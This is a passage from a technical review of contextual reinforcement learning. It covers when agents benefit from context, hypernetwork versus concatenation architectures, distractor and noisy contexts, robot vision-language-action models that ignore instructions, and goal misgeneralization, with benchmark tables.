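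In Pendulum, where the length was 1 to 2.2 times the default, giving agents the context made no meaningful difference to their average score. Agents with the context did better at some new lengths and far worse at others. Some training runs failed altogether, which made the averages very uncertain, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Whether context helps depends on which variable changes, as well as on the task. Benad and colleagues also used a Walker task, but varied gravity and the strength of the robot's motors instead of viscosity. In new contexts within the training range, an agent trained with domain randomisation and not given the context scored 909 out of 1,000, while an agent that received the context scored 904.

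### Fourteen tasks with and without conflicts

Benad and colleagues compared several kinds of agent on 14 tasks, five of which they label overlapping and nine non-overlapping. The overlapping tasks vary physical quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength. Most of the non-overlapping tasks reverse the controls in some contexts or swap two control channels. They trained each agent on 20 contexts, then tested it on those 20, on 20 new ones from the same range, and on 20 from outside that range.

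The first two columns of scores in the table average over all three sets of contexts. The scores are returns rescaled by the fixed bounds described earlier, not optimality ratios.

| Agent | Overlapping | Non-overlapping | Overlapping, outside range | Non-overlapping, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Context as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
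| Recurrent, no context (Amago) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Inferred context (DMA\*-SH) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Receiving the context as an extra input brought no gain over domain randomisation on overlapping tasks, but it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.74 on non-overlapping tasks. Amago, which stores a memory of earlier steps, did equally well on both kinds of task. DMA\*-SH, the method Benad and colleagues propose, infers the context from recent steps and had the highest scores.

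The split between the two groups isn't an independent test of the theory, because the labels depend partly on how well strong context-unaware agents performed. For example, the task of keeping $x$ near zero is labeled weakly non-overlapping because context-unaware agents had already done badly on it in the experiments of Beukman and colleagues. Treating the same agents' low scores as confirmation of the theory would be circular.

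The reversed controls are better evidence, because the designers built that conflict into the tasks. Scores on individual tasks are more informative than the averages. The scores in the next table are for new contexts within the training range.

| Task and what varies | Domain randomisation | Context as an extra input | Amago | DMA\*-SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass: mass and friction | 72 | 71 | 82 | 81 |
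| Point mass: mass and swapped controls | 54 | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| Point mass: mass and reversed controls | 17 | 75 | 66 | 78 |
| Cartpole: pole length and reversed controls | 659 | 930 | 668 | 972 |
| Reacher (hard): arm length and reversed controls | 291 | 724 | 916 | 848 |

The maximum is 100 for the point mass and 1,000 for the other two tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints has to touch a target.

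Swapping the point mass's controls hurt performance much less than reversing them. A command that pushes the mass up and to the right still does so after the two channels are swapped, and a push exactly along the diagonal has the same effect as before. A context-unaware policy can therefore make reliable progress in some directions. When the controls are reversed, only the "do nothing" command has the same effect in both contexts.

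### Domain randomisation can miss the best policy

Reversed controls don't fully explain domain randomisation's score of 17 on the point-mass task. At least 10 of the 20 training contexts must share a direction of control. A policy that served only those could earn about half the attainable return if it can handle different masses. It probably can, because domain randomisation scored 72 when mass and friction varied but the direction did not. Half of 72 is 36, more than twice domain randomisation's score with reversed controls, which was also 17 on the training contexts.

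By this estimate, training failed to find a much better context-unaware policy. Domain randomisation scored 61 points below DMA\*-SH, and at least 19 of those points were not due to the missing context.

Symmetry may be one reason. If normal and reversed controls are equally common, an agent that reverses all its actions swaps its returns in the two contexts, so its average return stays the same. Suppose the policy's pushes are random and symmetric around an average of $\mu$ in some state, and around zero everywhere else. The average return is then the same for $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so its slope at $\mu = 0$ is zero. An untrained network usually starts close to this point, where the slope favors neither direction. To do better, it would have to push consistently in one direction and fail in half the contexts. This is harder to discover in this task because the agent earns no reward until it reaches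 the goal.

### What agents gain from memory

Memory recovered most of the loss on some tasks but not on others. Amago scored 66 on the point mass with reversed controls, compared with 17 for domain randomisation, and it had the best score on the hard Reacher task. But in Cartpole it scored 668, only slightly more than domain randomisation's 659.

Differences between the agents make these results hard to interpret. Amago uses a different learning algorithm from the others and a much larger network. DMA\*-SH may also start with an advantage, because Benad and colleagues fill its memory with the results of random actions in each context before training begins. It may therefore have evidence about the direction of the controls before its first real decision, whereas the agents in the theory must make their first decision without any.

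DMA\*-SH infers a vector from recent steps, and the paper also estimates how much information this vector contains about each part of the context. On the point-mass task, returns rose sharply and reached their maximum just as the information about the direction of the controls levelled off. The vector then gained information about the mass, but returns didn't improve further. In the hard Reacher task, by contrast, returns kept rising as the agent learned more about the arm's length.

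The vector in DMA\*-SH contained less information about the full context than the vectors in simpler versions of the method, yet DMA\*-SH earned higher returns. This result illustrates the earlier distinction between a summary sufficient for control and one sufficient for prediction. To reach a goal, an agent must know which way its controls work, but it may only need a rough idea of the mass.

### Extra inputs or generated weights

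DMA\*-SH scored higher on non-overlapping tasks than an agent given the true context. The true context can't be less informative than an estimate of it, so the difference must come from how the agents learn and how their networks use the context.

The most common method is *concatenation*, which adds the context to the state as extra inputs. If the state is $s$ and the context is $c$, the first layer of the network computes

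$$W s + U c + b,$$

where the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the same in every context. The context shifts the result, but at this stage it doesn't change how the network responds to the state. Later layers have to produce any such change indirectly.

A *hypernetwork* is a network that generates weights for another network. In the Decision Adapter of Beukman and colleagues, it works as follows:

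1. The main network turns the state into 256 features.
2. The hypernetwork receives the context and generates the weights of a small module, the adapter.
3. The adapter reduces the 256 features to 32, expands them to 256 again and adds the result to the original features.
4. The last layer of the main network turns the new features into an action.

The context can thus change how the agent responds to the state, while all contexts share most of the network. DMA\*-SH uses the same kind of adapter but infers the context. It also gives the same generated weights to the policy, the network that estimates returns and a model that predicts the next state. The hypernetwork learns only from that model's prediction errors. When Benad and colleagues also trained it on the policy's learning signal, returns fell almost to zero.

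Beukman and colleagues trained context-aware agents to keep $x$ near zero. With one coefficient, all of them did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, with about 190 points out of 200. In the two-coefficient version described earlier, it earned about 160, and concatenation came second. A simpler method called cGate, which multiplies each state feature by a number computed from the context, was nearly perfect in the training contexts but poor outside them.

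An adapter that had ordinary weights and received the context as an extra input performed much worse than the version with generated weights, so the extra module alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Generating weights slows training. DMA\*-SH took 79% longer to train than a basic version that only adds the inferred context to the inputs.

### Why sign flips are hard for some networks

Benad and colleagues prove that networks with generated weights can represent some functions that networks using concatenation can't. Their example is the product $f(s,z) = sz$, where $s$ is the state and $z$ the context, both single numbers. When $z$ changes from 1 to −1, the response to every state changes sign.

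The proof relies on the fact that a standard network with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, computes a function made up of flat pieces. Within each piece, a change in the state has the same effect whatever the context. For the product $sz$ of state and context, that effect is $z$, so it differs between any two contexts. A network that uses concatenation can only approximate the product, and a closer approximation needs more pieces. A hypernetwork can generate $z$ as a weight and multiply the state by it.

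The theorem assumes that the context can take any value in some range. It doesn't apply when there are only two possible contexts. For states between −1 and 1 and a context $c$ that is either 1 or −1,

$$c\,s = |s + c| - 1.$$

A network with two rectified linear units can compute the sign flip exactly, so concatenation can represent it if the agent knows whether its controls are reversed. Benad and colleagues also consider this case easy, and say the main difficulty arises when the agent has to infer the context from noisy evidence.

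On the point mass with reversed controls, concatenation scored 75 in new contexts from the training range, close to the Decision Adapter's 78. The difference was much larger in the task of keeping $x$ near zero, where both coefficients vary continuously. On that task, concatenation scored 126 outside the training range and the Decision Adapter scored 172. Concatenation also had more trouble as the number of coefficients increased, up to six.

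But sign flips aren't the only cause. In Cartpole, where the agent knows whether the controls are reversed, concatenation scored 731 outside the training range and the Decision Adapter scored 808. The new contexts there differ from the training contexts only in pole length, so the agents also extrapolated differently to new lengths.

### Irrelevant context variables

Designers may not know which variables affect the task, so they may give the agent too many. Beukman and colleagues tested this in CartPole by adding distractors, variables that have no effect on the cart or the pole. Each distractor was 1 throughout training and 0 in the tests.

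One distractor made little difference. The agent that used concatenation scored close to the maximum with no distractors but did much worse with 20. The Decision Adapter still performed well with 100 distractors, clearly better than concatenation did with 20. The results were similar in Ant and in the task of keeping $x$ near zero.

A likely explanation is that the network can't distinguish a constant input from a constant. With 20 distractors $d_j$, a unit in the first layer computes

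$$w \cdot s + u \cdot c + b + \sum_{j=1}^{20} v_j d_j.$$

During training every $d_j$ is 1, so only the sum of $b$ and the 20 weights $v_j$ matters, and all 21 numbers get the same learning signal. If they all start at zero, they stay equal, and the distractor weights make up 20/21 of the constant the unit learns. That part of the constant disappears in the tests, when every $d_j$ drops to 0.

Further experiments support this explanation. The authors drew the distractors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the mean was 1 in training and 0 in the tests, the distractors did about as much damage as before. When the mean was 1 in both, even 100 distractors did little harm. But keeping the distribution the same doesn't always prevent damage. With a mean of 0 in both, 100 distractors still badly hurt the performance of concatenation in CartPole, and some runs of the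 Decision Adapter failed too.

Benjamins and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in Walker. Their agent that received only the viscosity learned to handle new contexts without a large drop in performance, unlike the one that received every context variable, including those that never changed. A context-unaware agent doesn't have this problem, which can make it the safer choice for tasks such as CartPole, where a single policy is good enough.

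### Inaccurate and badly scaled contexts

Errors in the context can also hurt the performance of an agent that relies on it. Beukman and colleagues added random noise to the context in the CartPole tests. As the noise increased, performance fell with both concatenation and the Decision Adapter, but more with concatenation, while the context-unaware agent was unaffected. The Decision Adapter outperformed the context-unaware agent until the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.5, equivalent to an error of 3 metres in the length of the pole.

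That threshold is probably too high. The comparison took place after 600,000 training steps, when the context-unaware agent was still averaging less than 400 points. With more training, it would probably have overtaken the Decision Adapter at a lower level of noise.

Adding a lot of noise to the contexts during training made concatenation more robust but the Decision Adapter less reliable, with some runs ending badly.

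The scale of the context also affects how well agents generalise. In another CartPole experiment, the authors trained agents on a single pole mass and tested them on masses up to 100 times as large. They first scaled the context so that the training mass had a value of 1 and the largest test mass a value of 100. Concatenation failed to generalise at all, and the Decision Adapter did worse than the context-unaware agent. Both context-aware agents did much better when the largest test mass had a value of 1 instead, even though the pole they trained on was the same.

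An agent trained with a constant mass, like one trained with a distractor, learns nothing about what the variable means. Under the first scaling, the network received a very large number during testing that it had never learned to interpret, while the second scaling kept the number small enough to do little harm. Beukman and colleagues therefore recommend scaling by a larger value than one expects to meet in training.

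### Training contexts that are too narrow

Agents also need enough variety in training to learn how their actions should depend on the context. Beukman and colleagues trained agents on eight different sets of contexts in the task of keeping $x$ near zero and tested all of them on the same range. Some of the sets led to poor results:

- The contexts −0.1 and 0.1 alone were not enough, although they include both signs. Pairs with larger values worked better.
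- Several contexts between −1 and 1 left the agents unprepared for larger values.
- A set without negative contexts led to poor generalisation, because the agents had never needed to reverse their actions.
- Contexts that were varied but very far apart also reduced performance.

The third case shows that an agent can learn to use context to resolve a conflict between contexts only if that conflict appears in training. If all the training contexts are positive, the agent can succeed by always acting in one direction, and it has no way to learn from training what a negative value means.

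Benjamins and colleagues tested the extreme case of training on only one context. They trained an agent on the default Pendulum task, without giving it the context, and then changed one variable at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default value. Changes to the range of starting angles and speeds had almost no effect. Changes to gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed often made the agent fail. Some of this loss may have been unavoidable, because a few of the altered tasks are harder even for an optimal agent and some may be impossible.

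More training doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the training contexts. Beukman and colleagues trained the Decision Adapter on eight contexts, each defined by two coefficients that could be −1, 0 or 1 but not both 0. It did well in new contexts at first, but got worse as training continued because it was overfitting to those eight.

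## Policies that ignore a context they are given

An agent that receives the context may still learn to ignore it. Like the agents that Beukman and colleagues trained only on positive contexts, robots that take written instructions may never face conflicting demands for the same situation in training. If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, many of these robots learn to do the scene's usual task whatever instruction they are given.

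### When the context adds no information

Let $A^{*}$ be the right action, $S$ the state and $C$ the context. The conditional mutual information

$$I(A^{*};C\mid S) = H(A^{*}\mid S)-H(A^{*}\mid S,C)$$

measures how much the context helps to determine the right action once the state is known. $H$ is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally likely actions and 0 if the action is certain.

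If no conflict state occurs in training, each state seen in training has an action that is right in every context. If $A^{*}$ is that action, both terms are zero. A policy that uses only the state can do as well in training as one that also uses the context, so training creates no incentive to use the context.

For example, suppose a robot works at a blue table or a white one. Both tables have a can of soup on the left and a carton of milk on the right. The last two columns show how often each combination occurs in two sets of training data.

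| Scene | Instruction | Right action | One instruction per scene | Two per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue table | "Take the soup" | Reach left | 50% | 25% |
| Blue table | "Take the milk" | Reach right | 0% | 25% |
| White table | "Take the soup" | Reach left | 0% | 25% |
| White table | "Take the milk" | Reach right | 50% | 25% |

If each scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the colour of the table determines the action, so the instruction adds 0 bits of information. A robot that looks only at the colour makes no mistakes in training, but it fails whenever someone asks for the milk at the blue table. If each scene comes with two equally likely instructions, the instruction adds 1 bit, and the same robot is right only half the time.

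The second instruction may also be rare. If it makes up 1% of the episodes at each table, knowing which instruction was given adds only 0.08 bits of information, and a robot that ignores the instructions is still right 99% of the time.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call the loss of this information "information collapse". They point out that the instruction can't tell the robot more about the action than the scene leaves open about the instruction:

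$$I(A;C\mid S) \le H(C\mid S).$$

If the scene reveals the instruction, the right-hand side is zero. The information can also be zero when the scene doesn't reveal the instruction. For example, "take the soup" and "take the can" require the same action at either table.

Computing the same quantity for a policy's own actions, instead of the right ones, shows whether the agent uses the context rather than whether it needs it. *InfoBot* (2019) used the quantity this way to penalise a policy for relying on its goal, so that the agent would follow a default behaviour unless the goal was worth consulting.

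### Robots without instructions

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so training treats the demonstrated movement as the right action. Many studies test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Each task in its Object suite has its own arrangement of objects, so the arrangement is enough to identify the task. In its Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

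Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took three models trained with instructions and tested them without instructions. Lian and colleagues instead trained a model without instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with instructions and then without them.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 10.0 |
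| $\pi_0$, removed at test | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 95.8 → 3.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, removed at test | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
| Lian and colleagues' model, never given | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 86.0 | 97.4 → 9.8 |

The model that never received instructions lost at most 8 points on the three suites where the scene reveals the task. On Goal, it succeeded about as often as a random choice among ten tasks would. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) gives the general limit. If $k$ tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language succeeds at most $1/k$ of the time. A context-unaware policy keeps the same fraction, $1/N$, when $N$ goals are very far apart.

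Other benchmarks contain scenes that reveal the task. Lian and colleagues measured 44.6% success without instructions and 47.8% with them on 24 RoboCasa tasks. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), removing a policy's language input raised its success on RoboTwin 2.0 by about 2.7 points.

$\pi_0$ did much worse on the Object suite without an instruction, even though the scene was enough to identify the task. This doesn't mean that it normally follows instructions, because it was trained only with instructions and a blank one may have disrupted it.

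Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of this test in *LIBERO-Plus*. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on the Object suite and dropped significantly only on the Long suite. The researchers suggest that long tasks require more guidance. But the later studies found the largest drop on Goal, as the information argument predicts.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

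Fei and colleagues tested whether robots would obey a different instruction, which a blank instruction can't show. They changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, while both were in the scene. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares scenes that reveal the task with scenes that don't. The study kept the starting state fixed but gave the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes on Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, but in at most 1% on Object, where it does. On Object, it nearly always completed the scene's usual task instead.

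These policies were trained separately, but a single policy trained on all the suites showed a similar contrast when the instruction was unreadable, succeeding in 100% of Object episodes and 10% of Goal episodes. On Goal, the policies without a readable instruction kept repeating one default task, such as turning on the stove, rather than choosing among the ten tasks at random.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) reports the same preference for the usual task in four models on the Object suite. When the instruction changed, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. In real scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

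A robot may also fail at a new task because it lacks the skill. Hou and Zhao tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on 59 new tasks in familiar scenes, and its success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4%. That drop alone doesn't show whether the robot ignored the instructions or couldn't carry them out. Jiang and colleagues' test is more informative because every object they asked for in simulation appeared in the training set and they recorded which object the robot approached.

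In one set of scenes, Fang and colleagues found that three models touched the requested object with the gripper in 39.0% of trials on average. When the researchers removed the object that the models usually picked up in those scenes, the average rose to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests that the instruction had some influence on the models, but often less than the familiar object did.

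An instruction can affect a robot's behaviour without reliably determining which object the robot chooses, so "ignored" can be too strong a word. Jiang and colleagues used simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the models' internal activity, even though the robots usually reached for a different one. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence also lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on the Object suite from 98.2% to 64.9%.

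### A redundant context may still have an effect

When the conditional mutual information is zero, policies that use the context and policies that ignore it can fit the training data equally well. Which kind the agent learns depends on its network, its earlier training and the learning method.

In the swapped-instruction test on the Object suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction was redundant for both models, but OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed the requested task.

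*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes an attempt to make a robot ignore its instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the image identified the task and made the instruction redundant.

When the square and the instruction conflicted, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes. According to the researchers, the model had no need to learn what the colours meant because it could already use language to fit the data.

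### Remembering where the object used to be

A robot can also respond to its instruction while ignoring the relevant part of the scene. In the example with two tables, the soup is always on the left, so a robot could learn that "soup" means "reach left" without looking for the can. Giving each scene two instructions isn't enough to prevent this, because the objects also have to change places.

| What the robot has learned | One instruction per scene | Two per scene | Two per scene, objects often swapped |
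|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the table's colour | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Soup is left, milk is right | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Find the requested object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Information from the instruction, given the scene | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from the scene, given the instruction | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last column is for the case where each object is on each side half the time. The robot needs both the instruction and the scene only in that case.

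*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both shortcuts among six models. When asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location used in the scene's usual task. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST went to where the requested object had stood in training, as did $\pi_{0.5}$ in most episodes.

When the researchers moved the object but kept the instruction the same, five models almost always returned to the object's old location. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 excluding successes that another shortcut could explain.

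To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked different connections inside $\pi_{0.5}$. Blocking the connections that let image processing use the instruction reduced the number of correct reaches from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action instead raised it from 29 to 64. Without that direct route, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. The conflict between the remembered place and the visible object affected success only after someone moved the object.

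*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 381 test runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ under changed instructions or scenes. In 52% the robot repeated the original task, and in 15% it carried out another task from training. The robot still used its cameras in these runs. When the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly, the arm corrected for the shift but grasped the wrong object.

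### Adding the missing conflict

Training data can make both inputs necessary by including scenes in which the same instruction requires different actions. Chen and colleagues did this by mirroring scenes and their demonstrations, then training on the original and mirrored versions together. The average success rate with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. With the same number of demonstrations, a real robot succeeded at new positions in 35 of 40 trials, up from 3.

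The robot must also be able to see which action the scene requires. When Chen and colleagues added data from Object scenes mirrored front to back, the right movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. The new data conflicted with the old, and the policy could hardly tell from the image which movement was right. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

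Adding new instructions to existing scenes also makes the instruction necessary. *CAST* (2025) compared two policies that differed only in whether their training data included these counterfactual labels. The policy trained with them succeeded about twice as often on manipulation tasks where distractors made several actions plausible. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence for the role of the data than a comparison between different models.

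More conflict doesn't guarantee success, though. When Hou and Zhao trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on five new tasks and one original task, its success rate on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they trained it on the same five tasks and all 40 original tasks, the rate reached only 4%. The few examples that required attention to language made up a smaller share of the data in the second case.

### When two goals coincide in training

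A similar problem arises when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

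Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. A wider range of positions can also help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

A little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

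*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the role of rare examples precise. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can lose more than a given amount $C$ on the intended goal. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Pursuing the proxy costs at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training that accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average can therefore accept the proxy whenever

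$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, if the proxy loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, its average loss in training is only 0.008. If all levels are distinguishing after deployment, its average loss is 0.8. Its worst-case regret is 0.8 both in training and after deployment.

In the experiments, the share of distinguishing levels needed for training to succeed varied by game. In two of the three maze games, domain randomisation learned the proxy unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the proxy was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

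With the cheese usually in the corner, all the methods that search for high-regret levels succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest method could edit levels and was given the best attainable return in each. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Without those returns, it estimated regret so badly that it did worse than domain randomisation in a game with keys and chests. When training contained no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create them.

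These methods also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. If the designer's reward function fails there too, finding more such levels doesn't teach the intended goal.

CoinRun resembles the cases of ignored instructions in that two policies behave alike in training and differ only when the test breaks a correlation. But the CoinRun agent receives no context. The coin is visible on the screen, so moving it changes the state, and a policy that sees the screen could collect it in every level. In the instruction tests, only the instruction changes, so no policy could succeed at both tasks without it. CoinRun is closer to the tests in which Zhang and colleagues moved an object and the robot returned to the object's old position.

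### The fixed-state test

The goal pairs in *EVOKE* are one version of a general test that changes the context while holding the state and history fixed, then checks whether the policy's actions change and whether the right actions do.

| | One action is right in both contexts | The contexts require different actions |
|---|---|---|
| The policy acts the same | Correct if it chooses that action | Wrong in at least one context |
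| The policy acts differently | Wrong in at least one context | Correct only if each action suits its context |

The table assumes that each context has exactly one right action in that state. Without the right-hand column, a benchmark can't show whether a robot follows instructions, because a robot that ignores a paraphrase passes just as one that understands it does.

A policy can change its behaviour in response to instructions and still fail to follow them. A robot that takes the milk when asked for the soup, and the soup when asked for the milk, uses a full bit of information from its instructions but is always wrong. *ReSteer* (2026) likewise notes that a robot policy that ignores language has almost no mutual information between instruction and action, but that high mutual information may reflect noise or confident mistakes.

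Many robot policies use random noise to generate movements, so the test should run each instruction several times or keep the random seed fixed. It should also record which object the robot moves toward, since task success also depends on motor skill. It should start from several points in an episode, because *ReSteer* found that insensitivity to language was concentrated at particular times.

The test also works for instructions about how to do a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) considers accurate advice that adds information to what the scene and the task already provide. If a policy uses that information, the advice should raise its success rate, or at least not lower it.

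*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy trained for the study on scenes with several possible targets. The policy reached the right object in 74% of scenes with the original instruction and in 72% when asked for another visible object. This is far better than the results on LIBERO's Object suite, but the study didn't include a matching policy trained on unambiguous scenes.

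But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still reached for something in 99% of the scenes and lifted something in 66%. It had learned to use the instruction to choose an object, but not to decide whether to pick one up. Every training scene contained something to pick up, so testing that decision requires instructions for which the right action is to do nothing.
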